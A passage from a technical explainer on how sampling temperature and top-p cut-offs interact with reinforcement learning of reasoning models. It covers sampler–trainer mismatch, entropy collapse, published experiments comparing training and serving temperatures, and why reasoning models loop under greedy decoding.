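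Temperature doesn't limit how good the best policy can be, since any policy available at one temperature is available at another with rescaled weights. It can still affect training. Two runs that start from the same pretrained weights, one at 0.6 and one at 1, sample different rollouts from the first step, and the factor $1/T$ changes the size of their updates. Experiments are needed to determine how much these differences matter.

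### Cut-offs and the sampling mask

Rescaling the last layer cannot reproduce top-p or top-k, because it cannot give a token a probability of exactly zero. The set of removed tokens also changes at every step, and top-p has to sort the probabilities of the whole vocabulary to find it, as *FlashSampling* (2026) describes. Training can have nearly the same effect by pushing a bad token's logit so low that the sampler almost never picks it, but then the model has learned to avoid that token and no longer depends on the cut-off.

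Developers still have a reason to use cut-offs in training. If a rollout contains one absurd token but reaches the right answer, the algorithm rewards every token in it, including the absurd one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) says that top-p and top-k avoid this by keeping extremely improbable tokens out of the training text.

Sampling with top-p during training introduces a mismatch between the sampler's probabilities and the trainer's. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. Before any update, this ratio should be 1. But with temperature 1 and top-p 0.8, the sampler removes "wait" and picks "so" with a probability of 0.73, while a trainer that ignores the cut-off computes 0.67, so the ratio starts at 0.91. The problem is worse for "wait", because the sampler never picks it and there are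 no samples of it to reweight.

DeepSeek's remedy, Keep Sampling Mask, carries the cut-off into training. While generating a rollout, the sampler records which tokens survived at each step. If $S$ is that set, the trainer computes

$$\pi_T^{S}(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u \in S} \exp(z_u/T)} \quad \text{for } v \in S$$

and gives every other token a probability of zero. In the example the trainer now also gets 0.73 for "so", and the ratio is 1 as it should be. The set stays the same for as long as the trainer reuses the rollout, even if the updated weights would by then have led to a different cut-off. DeepSeek found that top-p with the mask kept the model's language consistent during training.

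*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same fix in MAI-Thinking-1, another reasoning model. The paper's researchers took a simpler approach. They turned off the cut-offs, sampling at temperature 1 with top-p at 1 and no top-k. Every token could then appear, so no mask was necessary.

When the mask removes a token, that token drops out of the formula, so the derivative with respect to its logit is zero. The update can still move the logit, but only indirectly, through weights that all tokens share. If "wait" is outside the set at some step, training provides no evidence about whether "wait" would have helped or hurt there. An operator who later raises top-p to 1 brings back tokens whose probabilities reinforcement learning never directly corrected at those steps. Training without a cut-off would have sampled some of these tokens and made them rarer when the answers failed. In theory, the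 case for serving at the training settings is therefore stronger for cut-offs than for temperature.

### Two programs with the same weights

A similar mismatch can occur even when every sampler setting matches. Developers usually generate rollouts with a fast serving program, such as vLLM, and compute updates with a separate training program. The two programs load the same weights but differ in numerical precision and in the order they add numbers. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these differences cause the programs to assign different probabilities to the same token, so rollouts that look on-policy are slightly off-policy.

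The difference in probability is small on average, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that it can reach 1.0 for a few tokens, meaning that one program treats a token as certain and the other treats it as impossible. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because they send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones. DeepSeek records the route during sampling and forces the same route in training, much as it does with the mask, and calls this step crucial for stability. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* instead made the two programs' calculations agree to the last bit.

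Aghajohari and colleagues argue that developers should improve the policy as the serving program (which they call "the sampler") computes it, because that is what users will get. Most corrections instead try to improve the policy as the training program computes it. Their method copies the serving program's internal values, including logits, into the training calculation, and they treat DeepSeek's mask as a special case. In one test, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, while the serving program stored its numbers at much lower precision. Their full method, which also gives less weight to tokens where the two programs disagree, solved 55.9% of held-out puzzles after 600 steps, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method they tried. On mathematics problems with a larger model, the two methods performed equally well by the end, but the older one reached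 that level sooner.

This shows that weights can adapt to quirks of the program that generates their rollouts. Although none of it involved changing the temperature, it makes adaptation to temperature more plausible, because a change in temperature usually makes a far larger difference than rounding.

### Ten thousand tokens without a slip

How much could a mismatch in temperature cost? Suppose that each step of a solution has one right token and one wrong one, and that at temperature 1 the policy picks the right one with a probability of 0.999. The odds are 999 to 1. Changing the temperature to $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so at 0.6 they are about 100,000 to 1, and the right token has a probability of about 0.99999. Over 10,000 tokens, with no slip allowed, the difference is enormous:

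| Temperature | Right at one step | Right at all 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.9998 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.00005 |

The same figures apply when a developer trains a model at a temperature of 0.6 and an operator serves it at 1. To succeed nine times in ten, the model needs a gap of about 11.5 between the right and wrong logits after division by the temperature. At 0.6, a raw gap of 6.9 is enough. Further training then has little left to gain, and the operator gets the results in the bottom row of the table. If the developer had trained at 1, the model would have needed a raw gap of 11.5 to reach the same success rate, and it would still succeed nine times in ten when served at 1.

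This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model never recovers from a slip, but neither is true of real reasoning. A reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back, and some slips only change the wording. If the calculation were accurate, no model could have learned much at temperature 1. With 16 rollouts for each question, as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, only about one question in 1,400 would produce any right answers to learn from. Models that do learn from long rollouts at temperature 1 must either slip less often than the calculation assumes or recover from their slips.

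The assumption of a single wrong token matters less, because lowering the temperature to 0.6 helps more if 100 equally likely wrong tokens share the remaining 0.001. The chance of a run with no wrong tokens then rises to about 0.995.

A more serious limitation is that the example predicts harm only from serving at a higher temperature than in training. The most probable token in the example is always right, and lowering the temperature always makes that token more likely. The example therefore cannot explain the looping at low temperatures that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google warn about. Loops break the assumption that steps are independent, since each repetition makes the next more likely. They may also involve steps where the right token is the less likely one. If escaping a bad line of reasoning requires sampling a less likely token such as "wait", a lower temperature makes the escape rarer.

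### Training towards certainty

There is also a mathematical argument that serving temperature should hardly matter after enough training. Take a single step, and let $R_u$ be the average reward after picking token $u$. The derivative of the expected reward is then

$$\frac{\partial J_T}{\partial z_u} = \frac{1}{T}\,\pi_T(u)\left(R_u - J_T\right)$$

Training raises the logits of tokens that do better than average and lowers the others. As long as a worse token has any probability, the best token beats the average and its logit keeps rising, so no finite set of logits is optimal. Pure reward maximisation therefore drives the policy towards certainty. Once the gap between the best token's logit and the rest is huge, dividing it by a temperature of 0.6 or 1.5 changes the sampling probabilities very little. With a gap of 20 in the 10,000-token example, the chance of a clean run is above 0.9999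 at temperature 1 and about 0.98 at 1.5.

Yang and colleagues prove a result that makes this more exact. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when one token is certain. They show that it never falls as the temperature rises, and their proof implies that it changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

where the variance is that of the logits of the tokens the policy would pick. When one token is almost certain, the variance is almost zero, and temperature has almost no effect. They also describe entropy collapse, a premature narrowing of the distribution during training, as a common result of too little exploration. The movement towards certainty is therefore real, though developers often treat it as a fault and try to prevent it.

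Training also widens the gap slowly. The derivative contains the wrong token's own probability, so the push against that token weakens as it becomes rare. With plain gradient steps on two tokens at temperature 1, the gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, and widening it from 11.5 to 20 takes about 5,000 times as long as reaching 11.5 did. Most runs would stop well before 20. A model whose training stops once wrong tokens are rare enough at the training temperature has little margin for a higher one, so the earlier prediction applies again. Training does not favor either of two tokens that lead to equal rewards, such as two ways of phrasing the same step. The choice between them can stay random, but there a change of temperature affects only the wording.

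Many training algorithms also include a penalty that holds the policy near a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes one in OpenAI's early code for training on human preferences. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, multiplied by a strength $\beta$. If the policy could be any distribution over whole texts, the best one would be

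$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, write the expected reward minus the penalty as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is never positive, so the maximum comes when $\pi = \pi^*$.

This optimum preserves the reference model's uncertainty except where the reward favors some answers over others. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the reward is 1 or 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The odds of a right answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, which raises the success rate to 97%. The relative probabilities of the right answers don't change. The gaps between logits remain finite, so temperature still affects sampling however long training lasts.

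Developers differ on how strong the penalty should be. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different subjects call for different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues dropped the penalty. All else equal, a model trained with a weaker penalty in mathematics than in other subjects should tolerate a change of temperature better in mathematics.

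A sampler at half the training temperature squares the probability of each token and rescales at every step. The result can be quite different from squaring the probability of every whole text and rescaling, which would double the weight on the reward in the formula for $\pi^*$ and also sharpen the reference model. A lower serving temperature therefore doesn't necessarily push the policy further in the same direction as training.

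Suppose a solution can begin with token A, with probability 0.6, or token B, with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, and after B only one. Each text that starts with A has a probability of 0.06, so the text that starts with B is the most probable. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and renormalizing raises B's share from 40% to 82%. Halving the temperature instead lowers B's share from 40% to 31%, because temperature rescales the probabilities of A and B separately from those of the tokens that follow. If B is the right way to begin, lowering the temperature makes the model worse at this problem, even though no text contains a loop or an improbable token.

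## Experiments that vary the training temperature

Researchers test the effect of training temperature by training copies of one model at different temperatures and comparing them. Most of these experiments use small models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, because each temperature needs its own training run. *T1* (January 2025) reported that sampling rollouts at a high temperature made training steadier and the gains larger. Later studies tested particular values, and in most of them the worst was 0.6, which DeepSeek and Alibaba both recommend for serving. The researchers usually explain this result in terms of entropy.

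### Entropy and entropy collapse

At a single step, entropy (the spread of the next-token probabilities) is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

In the example with "so", "but" and "wait", the entropy is 0.44 at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at 1 and 1.02 at 2. The maximum, 1.10, would occur if the three tokens were equally likely. Papers usually report the average entropy over all steps in the rollouts. A model would average 0.3 if it were certain at nearly two thirds of its steps and had an entropy of 0.83 at the rest.

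Reinforcement learning tends to make the policy more certain, which lowers its entropy. In entropy collapse, entropy falls early and steeply, and the model settles on one approach to a problem before it has tried many others. Its rollouts for a question then tend to be all correct or all wrong, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, found that raising the temperature only delays the collapse in entropy. Entropy starts higher but keeps falling. A small KL penalty slowed the fall more reliably, as did a looser limit on how far one update can raise the probability of an unlikely token.

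### Constant temperatures

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, give the clearest numbers. They started from a model with 7 billion weights that had learned to reason by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with rollouts of up to about 16,000 tokens, at temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0. They served all the resulting models at 0.6 to score them, on two years of the AIME competition and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

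| Training temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The model trained at 0.85 did best on all four. It led by 2.3 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 it beat the model trained at 1.0 by only 0.1 points. Each AIME score averages 64 attempts per question, which Liu and colleagues say leaves a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on AIME 2024, so the 2.3-point lead is probably not just luck in sampling. It could still be luck in training, since two runs at the same temperature would also end with different scores. The model trained at 0.6 trailed by more than four points on AIME 2025, which is the result hardest to attribute to chance.

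Liu and colleagues calculate entropy after dividing the logits by the training temperature, and it changed differently in each run. At 0.6, it began at about 0.15 and never reached 0.2, which they interpret as too little exploration. At 1.0, it fell from about 0.4 to 0.22. Early rewards in that run were 3–4% lower than at 0.85, and Liu and colleagues conjecture that the shortage of reward pushed the model back towards the few things that already worked. At 0.85, entropy rose from 0.26 to 0.38. Based on these runs and other trials, their rule of thumb is to choose a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3.

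Drift, the distortion that appears when the sampler and the loss use different temperatures, doesn't explain these curves. If the loss had assumed a temperature of 1, rollouts at 0.85 would have sharpened the model and lowered its entropy, but entropy rose in that run. Entropy fell most in the run at 1.0, where the two temperatures could not have differed.

*EntroPIC* (2025) offers some separate evidence that entropy itself matters. Its method adjusts training continually to hold entropy at a target of 0.3 while the temperature stays at 1.0. It averaged 57.8% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for ordinary training at the same temperature. This suggests that steady entropy helps, but a comparison with only one target can't show that 0.3 is better than 0.2 or 0.5.

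*Scaling Up RL* compared temperatures that were further apart, 0.6 and 1.2. NVIDIA took another model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, this one with 1.5 billion weights, and trained it on a mixture of mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. At 0.6, both the average reward and the score on AIME 2024 got worse early in training. The reward at 1.2 started lower but climbed steadily and overtook the reward at 0.6.

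The low starting reward at 1.2 means little, because each run earns its rewards on text sampled at its own temperature, and text sampled at higher temperatures contains more mistakes. AIME scores are a fairer comparison. NVIDIA measured them during training with nearly the same sampler settings as in its final tests, which used a temperature of 0.6, so the model trained at 0.6 did worse even when sampled at 0.6.

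NVIDIA repeated the comparison in the seventh of its eight training runs, and the higher temperature again gave better rewards and steadier test scores. This happened even though the model was strong by then and might have been expected to gain more from refining what it knew than from exploring. NVIDIA presents these results as curves, without a table of final scores, and cautions that they may not carry over to other models.

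NVIDIA compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 when training Nemotron-Cascade, a model with 8 billion parameters, on code. Higher temperatures made the model more accurate but its entropy less steady, with a risk that entropy would rise uncontrollably and make training unstable. NVIDIA still used 1.0 for the code stage of its final recipe.

NVIDIA sampled at 0.6 in the stages that taught Nemotron-Cascade to satisfy human preferences and follow instructions, then at 1.0 in the stages for mathematics, code and software engineering. The instruction stage lowered the model's entropy, and the later stages at 1.0 raised it again. An operator who wanted to serve the model at its training temperature would have to choose between 0.6 and 1.0.

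The best temperatures in these experiments were 0.85, 1.2 and 1.0. These results are compatible because a model whose logits are farther apart needs a higher temperature to produce equally varied outputs. Liu and colleagues therefore state their rule in terms of entropy.

### Raising the temperature during training

If entropy falls at a constant temperature, a developer can try to compensate by raising the temperature as training goes on. An, Xie and colleagues developed a procedure for this in *POLARIS* (2025). They first measured how each starting model behaved at different temperatures. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B was roughly level from 0.6 to 1.4, fell slightly between 1.4 and 1.55, and collapsed above that. They also measured the variety of the rollouts by counting distinct four-word sequences.

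They recommend starting training at the edge of the level stretch, where rollouts are as varied as they can be without much loss of accuracy. They put the edge at 1.4 for Qwen3-4B and 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When they tried the usual values of 0.6 and 1.0 instead, performance declined during training.

After each stage they looked for the temperature that would restore the earlier variety, and used it for the next stage:

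| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS 4B | 1.4 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| POLARIS 7B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A run at a constant temperature did worse, and its reasoning did not grow as long. An and colleagues also found that after 800 training steps, both the plateau and its edge had moved to higher temperatures. One would expect this shift if training widens the gaps between logits.

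Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, reached similar conclusions for code, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Training at a temperature of 0.6 could fail outright. In the failed runs, output variety started below the level where other runs settled, and then kept falling. Training stayed stable even at 1.8, and the higher temperature had little effect on the final model. A low-temperature stage followed by a high-temperature one beat any constant temperature they tried.

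Li and colleagues advise changing the temperature in steps, because even a short continuous rise or fall could permanently alter the variety of the outputs. *Beyond Policy Rollouts* (2026), by contrast, found training unstable unless the temperature rose gradually. Its method adds noise to the model's internal representation of the text, and it made little difference whether the rise took 200 or 400 training steps. The methods are different enough that both results can be right, but neither supports a general rule about how to change the temperature. *Beyond Policy Rollouts* also found ordinary training at a constant temperature of 1.4 highly unstable in its experiments, though An and colleagues started training at that temperature.

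In Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, the choice of temperature hardly seems to matter. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights at three constant temperatures and on one rising schedule, and tested every version at 1.0. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training temperature | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
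| None (starting model) | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| 0.9 | 42.0% | 60.8% |
| 1.2 | 41.6% | 61.1% |
| 1.5 | 42.6% | 62.1% |
| 0.9 rising to 1.5 | 42.8% | 59.7% |

The rising schedule came first on one measure and last of the four on the other. The trained models' one-attempt averages are all within 1.2 points of each other, and the individual benchmarks are coarse. On AIME 2024, the rising schedule scored 16.7% and the constant temperature of 0.9 scored 20.0%, a difference of one question out of thirty. Dang and colleagues' own method, which learns the temperature during training, started at about 1.3 and then lowered it, the opposite direction from POLARIS.

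This result can be reconciled with the other studies. Dang and colleagues started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model as *Scaling Up RL*, but the lowest temperature in the table is 0.9, so they did not test the lower temperatures where NVIDIA had problems. They also stopped after 200 steps, which gave entropy less time to collapse. Training may work about equally well over a broad range of temperatures and fail below that range, and the lower limit may rise as training continues.

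### Comparing training and serving temperatures together

These experiments show that the sampler used in training affects the weights. Liu and colleagues scored all their trained models at one serving temperature, so the differences in score must come from the weights. The training temperature could have changed the weights in several ways, for example through the variety of the rollouts, the share of them that earned a reward, or the factor $1/T$ in the gradient.

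The same design can't show that a model does best at the temperature it was trained at. For that, one would have to train copies of a model at several temperatures and then serve every copy at each of them. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Part of such a grid can be filled in from Liu and colleagues' scores on AIME 2025:

| | Served at 0.6 | Served at 0.85 | Served at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
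| Starting model | 48.4 | 46.3 | 45.4 |
| Trained at 0.6 | 52.4 | ? | ? |
| Trained at 0.85 | 56.8 | ? | ? |
| Trained at 1.0 | 56.7 | ? | ? |

If weights adapt closely to the training temperature, each model should score best when served at the temperature it was trained at. If the best serving temperature depends only on the task, it should be the same for every model on a given task. An intermediate possibility is that models trained at higher temperatures score best at higher serving temperatures, but not exactly at their training temperatures.

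The starting model lost 3.0 points when its serving temperature went from 0.6 to 1.0. If training at 1.0 adapts a model to 1.0, that loss should shrink or become a gain for the model trained at 1.0 (bottom row), while the model trained at 0.6 should still lose points. Testing this requires no further training, only the missing scores, each of which takes 64 attempts at 30 questions, or 1,920 rollouts.

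A proper test would need several runs at each training temperature, because the expected differences are only a few points. The loss should use the same temperature as the sampler, or the results will mix the effects of drift and adaptation. Top-p should be off throughout, because its effect depends on the temperature.

Searches turned up no study that fills in such a grid for a reasoning model, though one may exist. Some studies come close:

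- *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) completes a single row. It served one trained version of Qwen3-4B at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with 256 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems. The model solved 58.25%, 61.40% and 59.10% of them at least once. The peak is at 0.6, but the whole spread amounts to about four problems, and with 256 attempts the measure says more about variety than about the quality of a typical answer.
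- *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested the 4B POLARIS model at 1.4 only, while it served the untrained Qwen3-4B at temperatures from 0 to 1.4. With attempts pooled across all those temperatures, the untrained model solved about as many problems at least once as the trained one. The comparison would have needed the same sweep of the trained model to show whether its best temperature had moved.
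- *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) varied the training method instead of the temperature. Models trained simply to be more confident got worse as the serving temperature rose, while models trained by reinforcement learning often got better. Training can therefore change which serving temperature works best, and the shift that An and colleagues saw points the same way.

Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the training temperature has such an effect. Their models' outputs settled at similar levels of variety whatever the training temperature. They measured variety on eight answers per question, the same number they sampled in training, so these were probably the training rollouts. If a model trained and sampled at 1.8 gives answers no more varied than one trained and sampled at 0.9, its logits must be further apart. In the simplest case they would be twice as far apart, and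 the first model served at 0.9 would behave like the second served at 0.45.

We would expect this result if the weights had absorbed the training temperature. But the entropies in Liu and colleagues' three runs did not settle at a common level, so the absorption may be partial or may depend on the model and the task. Models with equally varied outputs may also differ in accuracy.

### Recipes that train and test at different temperatures

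If matching were essential, researchers who choose both temperatures would presumably make them equal. They often don't. In the table below, the ratio is the testing temperature divided by the last training temperature:

| Model | Training temperature | Testing or recommended temperature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues' short-reasoning models | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
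| Liu and colleagues' best run | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1, then 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| POLARIS 4B | 1.4, 1.45, 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.93 |
| Dang and colleagues' coolest run | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.11 |

NVIDIA tested the *Scaling Up RL* model at half its training temperature, and it still beat its starting model by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding, so a mismatch of that size evidently doesn't ruin a model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the one matched model, trained and served at 0.6, scored lower than both mismatched models. A developer who plans to serve at 0.6 may therefore do better to train at 0.85. It remains unclear whether the model trained at 0.85 would have scored even higher if they had also served it at 0.85.

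*Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) offers a reason for the training and serving temperatures to differ. A high temperature in training exposes the model to more lines of reasoning, including failed ones it can learn from. During serving the model no longer learns, and temperature only reshapes the probabilities. On this account, the best temperature for exploring need not be the best for answering. But the training temperature also affects which policy earns the rewards, so a model trained at 1.2 has to learn to succeed despite the sampling errors that occur at 1.2.

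An and colleagues come closest to saying that a model must be served at its training temperature. They say their 4B model needs a higher serving temperature than Qwen3, and they test it at 1.4, the temperature at which its training began. It scored 79.4% on AIME 2025, against 65.6% for Qwen3-4B. Before this training, the model was about as accurate at 0.6 as at 1.4 on AIME 2024. If the same is true on AIME 2025, most of the gain must come from training rather than from the serving temperature.

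Cut-offs also differ between training and testing. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) keeps the temperature at 1.0 throughout but lowers top-p from 0.95 in training to 0.7 in testing to make the scores less variable.

In nearly all of these mismatches, the model was tested at a lower temperature or with stricter sampling than in training. The 10,000-token calculation predicted harm when a model runs hotter than it did in training. Only Dang and colleagues' coolest training run was tested that way, at a ratio of 1.11, and its score was in line with the others. The published recipes are therefore good evidence that operators can serve a model somewhat below its training temperature, but almost no evidence about serving it well above. The lowest ratio they cover is 0.5. Serving a model at 0.2 after training it at 1 would be a ratio of 0.2, low enough that the looping DeepSeek and Google warn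 about could outweigh any benefit from fewer slips.

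## Experiments that serve models at other settings

Experiments on the serving temperature are much more common than experiments on the training temperature because they require no training. A researcher can run the same questions on the same weights at several settings and compare the scores. The results are harder to interpret than they look, because a low score at an unusual setting has at least three possible explanations.

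Performance may drop because the serving setting is too far from the one used in training. If so, the best serving temperature should rise and fall with the training temperature, and models without reinforcement learning should behave differently. Alternatively, very predictable text and very random text may have faults that affect any language model. These faults should also appear in models without reinforcement learning and get worse as outputs get longer. The drop may also be noise from too few samples, in which case it should shrink or vanish in a repeat test with more samples.

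### Greedy decoding

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported that greedy decoding made models with long outputs repeat themselves more and made scores vary considerably between checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. DeepSeek therefore scored its models by sampling. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that sampling at 0.6 gave fewer repetitive answers and better scores than greedy decoding, both for its own model and for the one it started from.

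Some of the variation between checkpoints could be noise. Greedy decoding gives one answer per question, and on a 30-question test such as AIME, one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. *Light-R1* (2025) found that sampled scores from repeated runs of the same model differed by more than 3 points with 16 or fewer answers per question, and by about 1 point with 64. Chance alone would produce variation of about this size. If a model solves each of 30 questions half the time, its score has a standard deviation of 9 points with one answer per question, 2.3 points with 16 and 1.1 points with 64.

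Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, report a comparison that helps to separate the explanations. They used reinforcement learning to train two models with 1.5 billion weights, both on rollouts at temperature 0.7. Qwen2.5-Math writes fairly short solutions, while R1-Distill had learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Greedy and sampled scores differed by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math and by 12 to 18 points for R1-Distill.

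Greedy decoding was equally far from the training temperature for both models, so that distance alone can't explain why only one was sensitive to greedy decoding. Answer length is a more likely reason, since Jiang and colleagues allowed R1-Distill more than four times as many tokens per answer. They trained each model several times with different random seeds. The standard deviation across R1-Distill's runs was 0.4 to 1.0 points with sampling and 2.7 to 9.6 points with greedy decoding, which supports DeepSeek's observation about checkpoints.

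### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured repetition directly. They ran nine open reasoning models on two years of AIME problems at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with 20 answers per problem at each. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-word sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the rates were:

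| Model | How it learned to reason | Looping answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Imitating QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Imitating QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 4% |
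| Phi-4-reasoning | Imitating OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

Every model looped less often as the temperature rose. Within a family, smaller models looped more, and most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. The Phi-4 models instead looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would now present it.

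A mismatch with the sampling settings used in reinforcement learning doesn't easily explain these rates. The models that looped most had learned by imitation, so they had no rollouts of their own to adapt to. QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning and barely looped, even though greedy decoding is as far as possible from its training setting. Noise can't explain a range from 4% to 76% either, but it could easily explain the two-point gap between the Phi-4 models. The 20 greedy answers to each problem are nearly identical, so the test amounts to about 60 independent cases.

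Pipis and colleagues also tested ordinary chat models with greedy decoding, and Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct looped very little. Two others looped more, but still less than the reasoning models related to them. Pipis and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training text. Reasoning traces are full of restatements, backtracking and fresh starts, and each of these can lead the model back to a point it has already reached.

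### The mechanism of a loop

As in GPT-2, each repetition in a loop makes the next one more likely. Pretraining text includes some repetitive passages, such as lists and refrains, so once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, another copy is a good prediction. In real outputs, Pipis and colleagues found that the probabilities looked normal at the start of a loop and became more lopsided as it went on. They also trained a small model from scratch and found that including one pure loop per thousand training examples was enough to push the probability of another repetition towards 1.

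Low temperature then removes the way out. Suppose that one token at the end of each repetition decides whether the loop continues, and that at temperature 1 it continues with a probability of 0.9. After more repetitions, the probability rises to 0.99. The average number of passes before the model leaves is:

| Temperature | Early in the loop (0.9) | Later in the loop (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
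| 0.6 | 40 | 2,100 |
| 0.2 | 59,000 | 9.5 billion |
| 0 | Never leaves | Never leaves |

A cut-off can make this worse, as it did with "wait" in the earlier example. At temperature 0.6, the model's chance of leaving the loop is about 2.5% early on, so top-p at 0.95 would remove the exit token. A real model can usually leave a loop in more than one way and at more than one point, which is presumably why R1 works at its recommended settings.

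This explains why loops last but not why they start. Pipis and colleagues attribute the start to errors in learning, and they demonstrate two kinds of error with a small network trained to find paths through a graph.

The first demonstration involves a step that is hard to learn. At a junction with five paths, the training examples take the correct path 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. A network that learned this perfectly would always take the correct path under greedy decoding. But if the network can't tell the five paths apart, it divides the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Going back to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. The trained network reached its goal in only 5.5% of greedy attempts, although guessing a path would have succeeded 20% of the time.

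In the other demonstration, all five paths are equally good and the network only has to try them until one works. It learned nearly equal probabilities but slightly favored one or two paths, and it tended to favor the same ones each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding therefore kept retrying the same wrong paths and succeeded 44% of the time. The network succeeded about 99% of the time at every tested temperature above zero.

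### Whether temperature cures the cause

In the second demonstration, raising the temperature almost completely fixed the problem. At temperature 1, the network's routes were as short as those in its training examples. Raising the temperature helped much less when a step was hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues tested this by changing the training examples to include some exploration of wrong paths. Moving from greedy decoding to temperature 1 then increased the network's success rate from near zero to 72%, but its routes averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. The network was escaping its loops without having learned the right direction.

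They found a similar pattern in a real model. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on an AIME problem about pairing letters, repeating that each pair forms a word in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from OpenThinker3-1.5B and 50 from QwQ-32B, the model it had learned from. GPT-5 judged whether each continuation contained an idea that would help solve the problem. At temperature 0.7, 1 of OpenThinker3-1.5B's continuations did, compared with 34 of QwQ-32B's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32.

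Raising the temperature gave the smaller model more chances to find an idea it had assigned too little probability, but it remained far behind. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap" when the learning errors are large. Across the AIME problems, the smaller OpenThinker models still wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B at temperatures where loops had mostly disappeared. An operator who sees no loops at a temperature of 0.8 therefore can't conclude that the underlying problem is gone.

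This also affects how to read warnings about low temperature, such as Google's for Gemini 3. A developer may recommend 1.0 because its model has weaknesses that greedy decoding exposes, even if training did not adapt the weights to 1.0 in particular. A better model could work well at lower temperatures even if trained with the same sampler.

### Temperatures above 1

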